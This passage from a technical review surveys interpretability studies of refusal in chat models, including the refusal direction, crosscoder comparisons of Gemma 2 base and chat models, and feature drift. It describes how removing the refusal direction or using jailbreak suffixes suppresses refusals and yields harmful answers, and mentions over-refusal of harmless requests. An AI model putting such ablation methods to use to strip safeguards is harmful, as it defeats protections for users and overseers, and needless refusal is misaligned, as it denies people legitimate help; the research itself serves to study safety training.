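To connect the direction to training, Labunets took one tiny training step on each prompt and recorded how the activations moved. At layer 7, steps towards the first token of a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction on average. Steps towards the start of a compliant answer or a random English word moved them the opposite way. The main axis of movement matched the refusal direction only moderately, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56.

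These steps started from the finished chat model, which already had a working refusal direction and would probably use it when trained to refuse. They show that refusal training reinforces the direction. Taking the same steps from the base model would better test whether refusal training creates one.

### Varying the openings

If repeated openings concentrate refusal in one direction, varied openings should spread it across more directions. Labunets first compared sets of 80 harmful prompts whose refusals had between 1 and 16 different openings. In the sets with more openings, the stable rank was higher and removing the direction produced fewer additional harmful answers. But the sets also contained different requests, so their subject matter could have affected the result.

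A fine-tuning experiment removed that problem. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with sets of refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, balanced as evenly as possible. Labunets fine-tuned the finished OLMo 2 1B separately on each set and compared the models at the point where each first refused at least 60 percent of the questions. With more openings, the activations had a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction lowered the refusal rate less.

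Labunets also tracked two of the models throughout training. The largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. In both models, the drop then shrank with further training, so its size depends on the amount of training as well as the number of openings.

The concentration more likely comes from the shared wording than from a shared sense of danger, since the questions were harmless. But the model had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and the new training may have reused that ability.

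These results don't show that varied openings are a complete defence, and Labunets doesn't claim they do. The experiments removed only one direction, which Labunets estimated from the same prompts used for testing. The mathematical argument covers only SFT and only the first token. All the evidence comes from one small model and English prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that even models with identical training data can fail on different inputs when only the random seed used in pretraining differs.

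### More than one direction

The difference between two averages is always a single vector, so this method would return one direction even if a model used several. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) estimated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, beyond the model's abilities, or too vague. The directions were distinct, although those for safety and content policy were closer to each other than to the rest.

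Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on behaviour, with a similar trade-off between more refusals of harmful requests and more refusals of harmless ones. Removing them left other components of refusal in place. A possible explanation, from an SAE analysis, is that the different kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features belong to particular kinds and shape the style of the response.

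Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that refusal depends on cones of directions, according to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. In such a cone, any positive mixture of two directions that trigger refusal also triggers it. If both (1, 0) and (0, 1) triggered refusal, for example, so would (0.6, 0.8). A search for one effective direction in such a model could therefore succeed even though other directions would work too.

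This is consistent with the original interventions, because one direction can be enough to switch refusal on or off while others represent the reason for the refusal or its wording. Pan and colleagues also found that smaller directions in Llama 3.1 8B respond to role-playing and hypothetical stories, which fits this account. "The refusal direction" is therefore shorthand for a larger structure.

### Recognising harm and deciding to decline

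A model could recognise that a request is harmful or refuse it without doing the other. Activations averaged over harmful and harmless prompts mix recognition with refusal, because chat models normally refuse the harmful prompts. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them by taking a harmfulness direction from activations at the user's instruction and a refusal direction from activations at the template tokens that follow it.

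Moving activations along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while moving them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model represented the instruction as harmful. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model may refuse an instruction it internally represents as harmless. This might account for some over-refusals, such as declining to explain how to kill a Python process.

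The reverse can happen in a jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass safety training. *Minionese* cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. Arditi and colleagues had seen part of this in Qwen 1.8B Chat, where a nonsense suffix that made the model comply lowered its activation along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests. They contrasted this with earlier work in which similar suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harm. The two results are compatible if harmfulness and refusal have separate directions.

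*HARC* (2026) also treats the harm and refusal directions as separable, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the response begins. It proposes a fine-tuning method that couples the directions, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to a refusal.

This separation fits the idea that SFT connects an existing representation of harm to the words of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues found some support for this when they took refusal directions from four chat models and looked for them in the corresponding base models. The base models' activations aligned with these directions on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. A base model can therefore have activity along the direction that controls refusal in its chat version without refusing itself.

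### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests, although Arditi and colleagues assumed that they don't. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that three base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. Both groups refused only 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

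In two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal direction also worked before assistant training. Removing it almost eliminated the base models' refusals. Adding a direction taken from either the base or the chat model made the base models refuse more than 88 percent of harmful requests. In these two models, assistant training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

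This appears to conflict with the OLMo 2 result, but the two studies ran different tests:

| | Kissane and colleagues | Labunets |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, LLaMA 1 7B | OLMo 2 1B |
| Harmful requests | 100 from JailbreakBench | 60 from AdvBench |
| Evidence of refusal | A stock phrase at the start | The verdict of WildGuard, a safety classifier |
| Tests on the base model | Adding and removing a direction | Removing a direction |
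| Refusals before any intervention | 48 percent on average | Few |

The removal test has little chance of showing an effect in a model that rarely refuses. If a base model refused 3 of 60 requests, removing a direction could lower its refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points, however important that direction was. Adding the direction would be more informative. Labunets therefore says the result doesn't rule out other refusal mechanisms in the base model.

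A base model's refusal rate also depends partly on how strongly the prompt suggests an assistant. Kissane and colleagues labelled the two speakers, for example as a user and an assistant, and adjusted Gemma's template because the base model produced nonsense with the original. A follow-up test, reported in a discussion below their post, found that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13 percent of harmful requests with simple speaker labels. With an opening line describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were claims of confusion or inability.

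Pretraining data might explain the difference between the studies. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, and Qwen 2's data included text written by earlier Qwen models, so commenters suspected something similar for Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 also came after ChatGPT, whose refusals could have entered their training data from the web. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen's base model has only half as many parameters as OLMo 2 1B.

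LLaMA 1 7B is the best check on this because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so copied ChatGPT refusals can't be the whole explanation. But its refusals were short and blunt, and removing the refusal direction didn't stop them. Adding a direction taken from the base model often produced claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

This pair is especially relevant because Vicuna 7B, the chat version of LLaMA 1, had only SFT. Vicuna's refusals were long and moralising. Removing a direction estimated from Vicuna's own activations stopped them, but removing one estimated from the base model did not. Here SFT seems to have added a refusal mechanism or substantially changed the old one. However, LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so its limited ability may explain some of the difference.

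The origin of the refusal direction therefore seems to depend on the base model. Assistant training strengthened an existing direction in Qwen and Gemma, while SFT did more to build one in Vicuna. No one has yet tested whether OLMo 2's final direction can make its base model refuse, so OLMo 2 could fit either pattern.

### Answers that remain behind a refusal

When a model refuses a question, it can seem not to know the answer, especially if it says that it has no opinion or no data. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusing models still encoded an answer. They asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa and compared the results with people's actual answers. Of the 864 questions, 29 covered topics that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and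 domestic violence.

When a model refused, the researchers used the probabilities it had assigned to the valid answers at the first token of its response. Suppose the probabilities for the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 were 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. Rescaled to sum to one, these become 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, for an average answer of 1.8. If the survey average was 1.5 on this four-point scale, the model would score 1 − 0.3/3, or 0.9.

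On the 29 sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave openly. The gap is small, but it shows that the models hadn't lost the information when they refused. Human reviewers found answers in 136 of 500 supposed refusals, but the gap widened when the researchers excluded such responses. On a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the average scores did not differ. Relabelling the answer options also changes the measure, so it provides little information about any single question.

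Interventions on two chat models gave more direct evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, changing the strength of the refusal direction moved the refusal rate from 0 to 100 percent, with 20 test items at each strength. When the refusals stopped, the model gave the answer to which it had assigned the higher probability. The DPO version of Tülu 3 8B answered some questions for one country but refused them for another. Copying activations from the answered case into the refused one produced an answer in 42 of 48 pairs, while copying them the other way produced a refusal in only 7.

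The copying result covers only eight questions. A control also weakens the case that one direction was responsible. In Llama 3.1, removing random directions stopped refusals about as well as removing the refusal direction. At layer 17 of Tülu 3, removing the refusal direction worked better than removing random ones, but removing random ones still stopped 88 percent of refusals. These refusals may have been easy to disrupt.

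Zahraei and colleagues attribute the suppression mainly to preference training. In OLMo 3 32B, the refusal rate on sensitive questions fell from 20.5 percent in the base model to 9.3 percent after SFT, then rose to 18.6 percent after DPO and 35.7 percent after reinforcement learning. The answers the model did give became more accurate after SFT and again after DPO, then stayed about level after reinforcement learning.

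They also found an SAE feature in Tülu 3 8B that responded mainly to the sensitive questions, and they took its presence after DPO as a sign that DPO had created it. But they looked for it only in the DPO version and the final model, so SFT could have created it. In OLMo 2, the refusal direction was already there after SFT. Later training may therefore have extended an existing way of refusing to more topics.

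## Gemma 2 before and after chat training: new features or old ones reused

Researchers found the refusal direction because they already knew which behaviour to look for. A crosscoder lists the differences between two models without requiring researchers to choose a behaviour first. Its most detailed test so far compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. Google trained the chat version with reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as SFT, so the comparison measures their combined effect.

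In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to find features that seem to exist only in the chat model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied the same pair of models and argue that chat training mostly makes existing features fire in new places.

### One dictionary, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, adapted the sparse autoencoder to describe two models at once. Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder takes an activation from each and computes a single list of feature strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from that list. Leaving out constant terms,

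$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

Each feature $j$ therefore has one strength but two vectors, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base vector does nothing useful, and training should shrink it to zero. The usual score compares the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

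A feature scores 0.5 if its base and chat vectors are equally long, and 1 if its base vector is zero. Minder and colleagues call a feature shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it scores at least 0.9.

A crosscoder treats a concept as the same feature in both models if it fires on the same texts, even if its direction differs. A harm direction that rotates from (3, 4) to (4, 3) can therefore remain one feature with two vectors. But a concept that keeps its direction and starts firing on different texts can look like a new feature.

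### How the penalty makes shared features look new

The original crosscoder minimises

$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

The last term keeps the description sparse by penalizing each active feature in proportion to the lengths of its two vectors. Minder and colleagues showed two ways this penalty can make a feature look chat-only when it isn't.

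They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 4 to the chat model's activation and one of length 1, pointing the same way, to the base model's. Let its strength be 1 whenever it fires, and let λ be 3. Representing the base part in full adds 3 to the loss through the penalty, while ignoring it adds only 1 through squared error, so the crosscoder's loss is lowest when the base vector is zero. For the chat part, the best length is 2.5, which adds 9.75 to the loss, compared with 16 for ignoring it. The feature now has a score of 1, as if the base model lacked the concept. The true lengths of 1 and 4 would have given 0.875, which is below the cutoff.

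This is so likely because the penalty adds the two lengths separately. If it used the length of the two vectors joined end to end, including the base part would raise it only from 4 to $\sqrt{4^2 + 1^2}$, or about 4.12. Lindsey and colleagues preferred the sum partly because it helps to uncover features specific to one model, but the same property also produces false ones.

The second problem, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. Suppose both models represent danger in the same direction, but on partly different texts:

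| Text | Danger present in the base model | Danger present in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a bomb recipe | Yes | Yes |
| A request for an insulting joke | No | Yes |
| A report from a war | Yes | No |

An informative dictionary would have one shared feature for the bomb request and a one-sided feature for each of the other texts. But the crosscoder can also use just two features, a chat-only one that fires on the first two texts and a base-only one that fires on the first and third. If each vector has length 1, the penalty for the bomb request is 2λ either way, because one feature with two vectors is penalized as much as two features with one vector each. The reconstructions are also identical, so the original loss doesn't favor the informative dictionary.

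Minder and colleagues therefore switched to a BatchTopK crosscoder, which does not penalise length. It limits how many features can be active on average and keeps those that contribute most. On the bomb request, one shared feature uses less of that limit than two one-sided features, so training favours the shared one.

### Checking a feature against the base model

To find out how often these problems occur, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only feature and asked how well it would explain the base model's activations after all. Their method, latent scaling, finds the multiplier

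$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

over many texts $x_i$, does the same for the chat model, and divides the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

In the shrinkage example, the chat vector has length 2.5, so the multipliers are 1/2.5 = 0.4 for the base model and 4/2.5 = 1.6 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.25, which recovers the concept's relative strength. In the decoupling example, if the chat-only feature fires equally often on bomb requests and insulting jokes, the base model has the concept half the time and the ratio is 0.5.

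The same calculation can distinguish the two problems. After shrinkage, the missing concept is in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder fails to rebuild (the error), while after decoupling it is in the part that other features have rebuilt (the reconstruction). Minder and colleagues computed a ratio for each part and counted a chat-only feature as genuinely chat-specific if the ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

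### What they found in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 activations, using web text and chat logs. Each dictionary had 73,728 features, of which about 100 were active at a time. They repeated the comparison on two Llama pairs and on two pairs made up of a model that already had assistant or reasoning training and a further fine-tuned version of it. In this table, a chat-only feature counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6. For the last two pairs, "chat-only" means exclusive to the further fine-tuned version.

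| Models compared | Original crosscoder: chat-only features | Share that are false | BatchTopK: chat-only features | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
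| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

In Gemma, the BatchTopK crosscoder classed 62,373 features as shared, or 85 percent of the dictionary. The 134 features it classed as chat-only are not a reliable count of the concepts chat training added, because that number depends heavily on the length cutoff. When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest length scores, 301 had both ratios below 0.2 and 2,035 had both below 0.6, compared with 13 and 982 for the original crosscoder. BatchTopK therefore finds more features that are largely specific to the chat model, even though far fewer pass the strict length cutoff.

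BatchTopK also favours shared features. It favours a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) tested crosscoders on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts and found that they learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts but also produced more false ones. On real models with planted changes, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found that a BatchTopK crosscoder recovered the relevant features in only five of ten cases. A low count of new features is therefore weak evidence that training added little.

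The chat-only features are fairly easy to interpret. By contrast, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tended to fire often and on mixtures of unrelated things. One feature in Gemma responds to false statements by the user. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), it has a strength of 48 when the user says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 when the user says it is in Paris. Another responds to personal questions, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others respond to jokes, requests for a summary, questions that leave out necessary information, and questions about current events that the model can't know.

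Several features distinguish kinds of refusal. One fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people. A second does the reverse, and a third fires on both. A fourth fires after the model has refused for any reason, including when it has refused to say where Paris is.

To test whether the refusal features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added two of them to the chat model's activations while it read "How do I make cheese?" With the feature for harmful instructions, the model said it "cannot provide instructions for making cheese at home" and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotype feature, at five times the strength, it warned that stereotypes are harmful. In both cases, the model then went on to talk about making cheese. The features can start a particular kind of refusal, but they don't sustain it. This resembles the earlier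 finding that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions that shape the style of the response.

### How much of the change the crosscoder captures

A list of interpretable features could still miss most of what makes a chat model behave differently from its base model. To measure this, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid that ran the base model up to layer 13, modified its activations, and passed them through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token predictions and the chat model's. The divergence was largest with unmodified base activations, and they calculated how much of it each modification removed across 512 conversations.

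Restoring everything the crosscoder had learned about the difference between the models closed 59 percent of the gap over whole responses and 78 percent over tokens 2 to 10. The average gap was also more than three times as large over those nine tokens as over the full response, which agrees with the earlier finding that base and chat models differ most near the start of a response.

Adding the top half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest length scores closed 50 percent of the gap over the nine early tokens, while adding the bottom half closed 6 percent. In the original crosscoder, ranking by length score was useless, but ranking by latent scaling worked almost as well as the BatchTopK ranking. This is the best evidence that latent scaling detects real differences, because it predicts an effect on the output without using that effect in its calculation.

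The crosscoder misses much of the difference between the base and chat models. Over full responses, Minder and colleagues closed slightly more of the gap by restoring only what the crosscoder had failed to rebuild than by restoring what it had rebuilt. The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because either part alone may be enough to change a prediction. Over the first nine tokens, restoring what the crosscoder had missed closed much less of the gap than restoring what it had rebuilt. The crosscoder seems to describe how a chat model begins a response better than how it continues one.

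This is partly a limitation of crosscoders and not of dictionaries in general. Dumas and colleagues trained an SAE directly on the chat activation minus the base activation. Restoring its reconstruction closed 88 percent of the gap, while restoring its error closed only 30 percent. Even a version with 2,304 features closed 82 percent. But such a dictionary can't show whether a feature is new. If a concept grows from length 1 to length 4 along an unchanged direction, the difference is a vector of length 3 along that direction, and a new concept of length 3 would produce the same vector.

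The hybrid also keeps the chat model's layers after layer 13, regardless of its activations, so the gap excludes the changes that training made to those layers. The percentages apply only to what has changed by the middle of the network.

### The role of template tokens

About 40 percent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's message from the response. To test how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The hybrid's predictions were as close to the chat model's as those they got by adding the more chat-specific half of the top features, or slightly closer. They excluded the first token of the response from the comparison because the hybrid predicts it from a template token and would match the chat model almost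 automatically.

The markers come after the user's message, so a model can use them to collect information about the request before it starts to answer. Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal directions at these positions. Minder and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leong and colleagues that found refusal relies on information gathered there.

These features also make it harder to tell what is new. The base model presumably saw few chat-template markers in pretraining, so nearly anything the chat model computes at them will be absent from the base model at the same tokens. A feature that marks a request as dangerous at the end of a message might be new, or the chat model might have learned to copy an old danger feature to a new position. Minder and colleagues also reanalysed a smaller crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same models without Gemma's template. Of its 16,384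 features, 265 (1.6 percent) were chat-only, compared with 4.3 percent in their own original crosscoder. They suggest that the missing template partly explains the lower share, though the smaller dictionary may have contributed.

### Describing chat models with base dictionaries

Galichin and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, training SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They trained the SAEs at three depths in each model, using two billion tokens of web text. Each SAE had 65,536 features and used 100 at a time. If chat training mostly reuses old features, these SAEs should still describe the chat models well. The chat models all had preference training or reinforcement learning after SFT.

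Applying a base model's SAE to its chat version raised the share of variance the SAE failed to explain by 7 to 8 percentage points. About 5 points came from switching to chat text while keeping the base model, and only 2 or 3 from switching to the chat model. The base SAE explained about 9 points less variance than an SAE trained on the chat model itself. That gap may be an underestimate, because the chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data. Qwen models showed very little loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

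Such a small loss shows that the two models' activations have much in common, but it doesn't rule out new features. If chat training added a few directions that carried 2 percent of the variance, a base dictionary that missed them would lose about 2 points. Features that carry little variance can still strongly affect behaviour, as one direction does for refusal.

Galichin and colleagues tested whether the SAE transferred simply because the activations hardly changed. They ran both models on the same web text and selected the tokens at which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13 to 17 percent of the total. Even at these tokens, the SAE's error in rebuilding the chat activation was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so it was capturing something specific to the chat model.

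The two models also activated different features at these tokens. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, they share about 18 at 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the dictionary stays useful but a given text now activates a different selection of features from it.

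Typical drift is probably smaller than this measurement suggests, since it covers only the tokens that changed most. A slight shift in an activation can also change which features are among the 100 strongest. How much of the drift reflects a change in meaning is hard to judge without knowing how much overlap would remain after a random shift of the same size.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction from old features

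For a causal test, Galichin and colleagues returned to refusal in Gemma 2 2B, at layer 15. They computed the refusal direction in the usual way, then tried to build it from the base model's dictionary. They ran harmful and harmless requests through the chat model, picked the 64 features whose strength rose most on the harmful ones, and found the non-negative combination of their vectors that best matched the refusal direction. They repeated this with features chosen from the base model's activations. The two sets of 64 had only 5 features in common.

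| Features chosen from the activations of | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the rebuilt direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| The base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

Removing the direction built from the chat model's list worked as well as removing the real refusal direction. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the features behind refusal already existed and that chat training made them fire on harmful requests.

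A cosine of 0.51 means that the features account for 26 percent of the direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26), leaving out the other 74 percent. The match is still much better than chance, since 64 random directions among the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations would typically allow a cosine of no more than about 0.17.

It is puzzling that removing such a partial copy works so well. The 26 percent may contain the part that later layers use, or refusals in this model may be easy to disrupt, as they seemed to be in Llama 3.1. Removing the direction built from the base model's list had much less effect, which is some evidence against the second explanation. But that direction was also further from the real one, so a comparison with random directions would be more convincing. Adding the copy is a harder test, and it induced refusals only half the time. A least-squares copy with a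 cosine of 0.51 is also only about half as long as the original, so if the researchers added it without rescaling, the weaker push may explain some of the shortfall.

A bigger problem is that a base SAE can only describe the chat model in terms of old features. If chat training created a new direction, the SAE would represent it with whichever old features came closest, and those would appear to start firing on harmful requests. The 64 features would count as reused only if they had a related meaning in the base model, such as danger or disapproval, and the cosine can't establish that. When Dumas and colleagues used a base SAE to look for chat-specific features in Gemma 2 2B, the results weren't interpretable. They list several possible reasons, including template tokens, too little training and too great a difference between the models.

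### How far the two accounts conflict

Part of the dispute is about what counts as the same feature. A crosscoder matches features by the texts they fire on, whereas Galichin and colleagues match them by their entry in the base dictionary. Suppose the base model uses one direction to represent danger when it reads war reports, and the chat model uses the same direction for requests to build a bomb. The crosscoder will class the second use as chat-only, while Galichin and colleagues will class it as an old feature that has drifted. Latent scaling doesn't resolve this, because it checks the base model only on texts where the chat feature fires, and war reports aren't among them.

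Minder and colleagues list as a significant limitation that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one with a new firing pattern. Their data contains apparent examples of reuse. In the original crosscoder, they found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60 percent of these pairs fired mostly on different texts, which suggests that the two models represent the same concept but use it in different contexts.

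The BatchTopK crosscoder provides some evidence that chat training creates new features. None of its chat-only features had a cosine above 0.9 with any shared or base-only feature. If the chat model had simply redirected existing features, such near-copies should have turned up. But a chat-only feature could be a combination of several old ones, and its direction could have rotated during training. Only 61 percent of the shared features had base and chat vectors with a cosine above 0.9, so moderate rotation seems common even for concepts that both models have.

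Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with chat layers one after another and asked each hybrid who had trained it. Early in the replacement, the model named ChatGPT and OpenAI. With about half the layers replaced, it followed instructions, but it identified itself as Google's Gemma only once replacement reached layers 20 to 25. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the chat layers had represented the model as a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot most familiar from pretraining. On this reading, chat training connected the model to an existing idea of a chatbot and taught it a specific identity in later layers.

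Studies of reasoning models lean towards reuse of old features. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used crosscoders to study SFT on reasoning data and found that the training repurposed shared features and suppressed some that only the base model had. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* builds hybrid models by combining directions that trigger reasoning steps in a base model with a classifier that determines when to apply them. But learning when to backtrack in a proof may be quite different from learning to answer as an assistant.

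Reuse is currently the better explanation for refusal in Gemma. The strongest evidence is that in the larger Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's refusal direction already worked in the base model. Nobody has run the equivalent test for features such as false information and personal questions, and the evidence fits either account. The features that fire on template tokens are the most likely to be new, at least in where the model computes them.

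### Experiments that could decide

In their refusal experiment, Galichin and colleagues removed the 26 percent of the refusal direction that old features can rebuild. A small addition would be to remove only the other 74 percent and test whether it matters. If the model kept refusing, the old features would be enough to explain refusal. If it stopped, and removing random directions didn't have the same effect, that 74 percent would need a separate explanation.

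A more general test would compare a base model with a version trained further only with SFT, to rule out effects of later training. Researchers would find the chat-only features and look for each one in the base model. Because directions can rotate, they would first need to translate between the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken translated between Llama and Qwen chat models by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then steered one model with a feature and the other with its translated version, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. Many features that a standard crosscoder ranked as most exclusive had nearly the same effect in both models.

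To apply the test to a base model and its SFT version, researchers would search a large sample of ordinary web text for passages on which the base model uses the translated direction, and they would add that direction to the base model to see what it writes. If the false-information feature were old, it might fire in the base model on passages where someone corrects a mistake, and adding it might make the base model write corrections. If the feature were new, the translated direction would do no better than random directions in either part of the test, even though adding the original direction changed the SFT model's responses.

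Repeating the test at checkpoints during SFT would show when each feature changed. The method Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* would suit this, because it starts with the base model's dictionary and fine-tunes it to follow the changes. Researchers would also need to train each dictionary several times to rule out features that appear in only one run.

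## What the supervised stage changes by itself

Gemma 2's chat version was also trained with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show the effect of SFT alone. In other studies, researchers isolate SFT by fine-tuning a model themselves or by using a checkpoint that the developer saved before later training began.

### Two measures of the same change

Chopra took the first route and fine-tuned four fresh copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task. Three copies trained on 2,000 examples each, of refusing harmful requests, solving school mathematics problems or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The fourth trained on only 50 examples of calling software tools. After the refusal run, activations on held-out examples had these cosine similarities with the originals:

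| Layer (of 26) | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| 13 | 0.996 | 0.883 |
| 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The two figures for layer 22 can both be right. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation from (5, 1, 0) to (5, 1, 1), and the first number is close to 5 for every input. The cosine between the two vectors is √(26/27), or 0.981. But an SAE subtracts a fixed vector before encoding, which can remove a component that all inputs share. If the SAE has one feature for each remaining number, its feature activations change from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the cosine between them is 1/√2, or 0.707. The original activations have a higher cosine because the component they share is much larger than the change.

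Because SAE features switch on at a threshold, a much smaller change can produce the same SAE similarity. Suppose the third number rises only from 0.9 to 1, and both features switch on at 0.95. The SAE description still changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), although the raw cosine is now 0.9998. A low SAE similarity may mean that SFT added something substantial, or only that many features were already close to switching on. Chopra did not test random shifts of the same size, which would have shown how much of the drop to expect from thresholds alone.

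Most of the change came early in the run, with the first 400 refusal examples producing about four fifths of the drop in SAE similarity at layer 22. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found something similar with crosscoders on Qwen3-4B-Base. The 50 features most specific to the SFT model stayed largely the same from one checkpoint to the next, while the lists under reinforcement learning hardly overlapped. The low overlap is harder to interpret, because if reinforcement learning changed the model only slightly, the ranking would be mostly noise and the list would change between checkpoints anyway.

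### Does safety training act on early layers?

Chopra's more surprising claim is that safety training disturbs early layers more than other tasks do. To test this, Chopra found the main directions in which each run moved the activations, added a typical amount of each direction to the original activations, and counted the SAE features that switched on or off. Chopra then flagged the directions that switched unusually many features and listed the ten most affected features for each. The refusal run had 30 listed features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. At the same layers, mathematics had 10 and 20, sentence judgement 10 and 10, and tool calling 10 and 50.

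These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because each is ten times the number of flagged directions. A layer with one very disruptive direction would score lower than a layer with three mildly unusual ones. The refusal run had three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. One of the three accounted for 89 percent of the variance in the run's change at layer 7, so the other two could account for at most 11 percent together. The counts rank layer 7 above layer 22 in the refusal run, but Chopra's similarity figures show that layer 22 changed most in every run, including that one.

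The experiment was also small. Its instruction-tuned starting model probably refused many of the harmful requests already, which may be why the refusal run changed raw activations less than the runs on the other two main tasks. A language model sorted the affected features into categories using automatically generated descriptions, and labelled only 2 of the 30 features at layer 7 and none of the 10 at layer 22 as safety features. Chopra also concludes that SFT disrupts unrelated abilities, because features labelled as code were prominent in the mathematics and sentence runs (5 of 20 features in one and 4 of 10 in the other), but did not test whether the models became worse at programming or whether any of the changes affected behaviour.

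### Why studies disagree about depth

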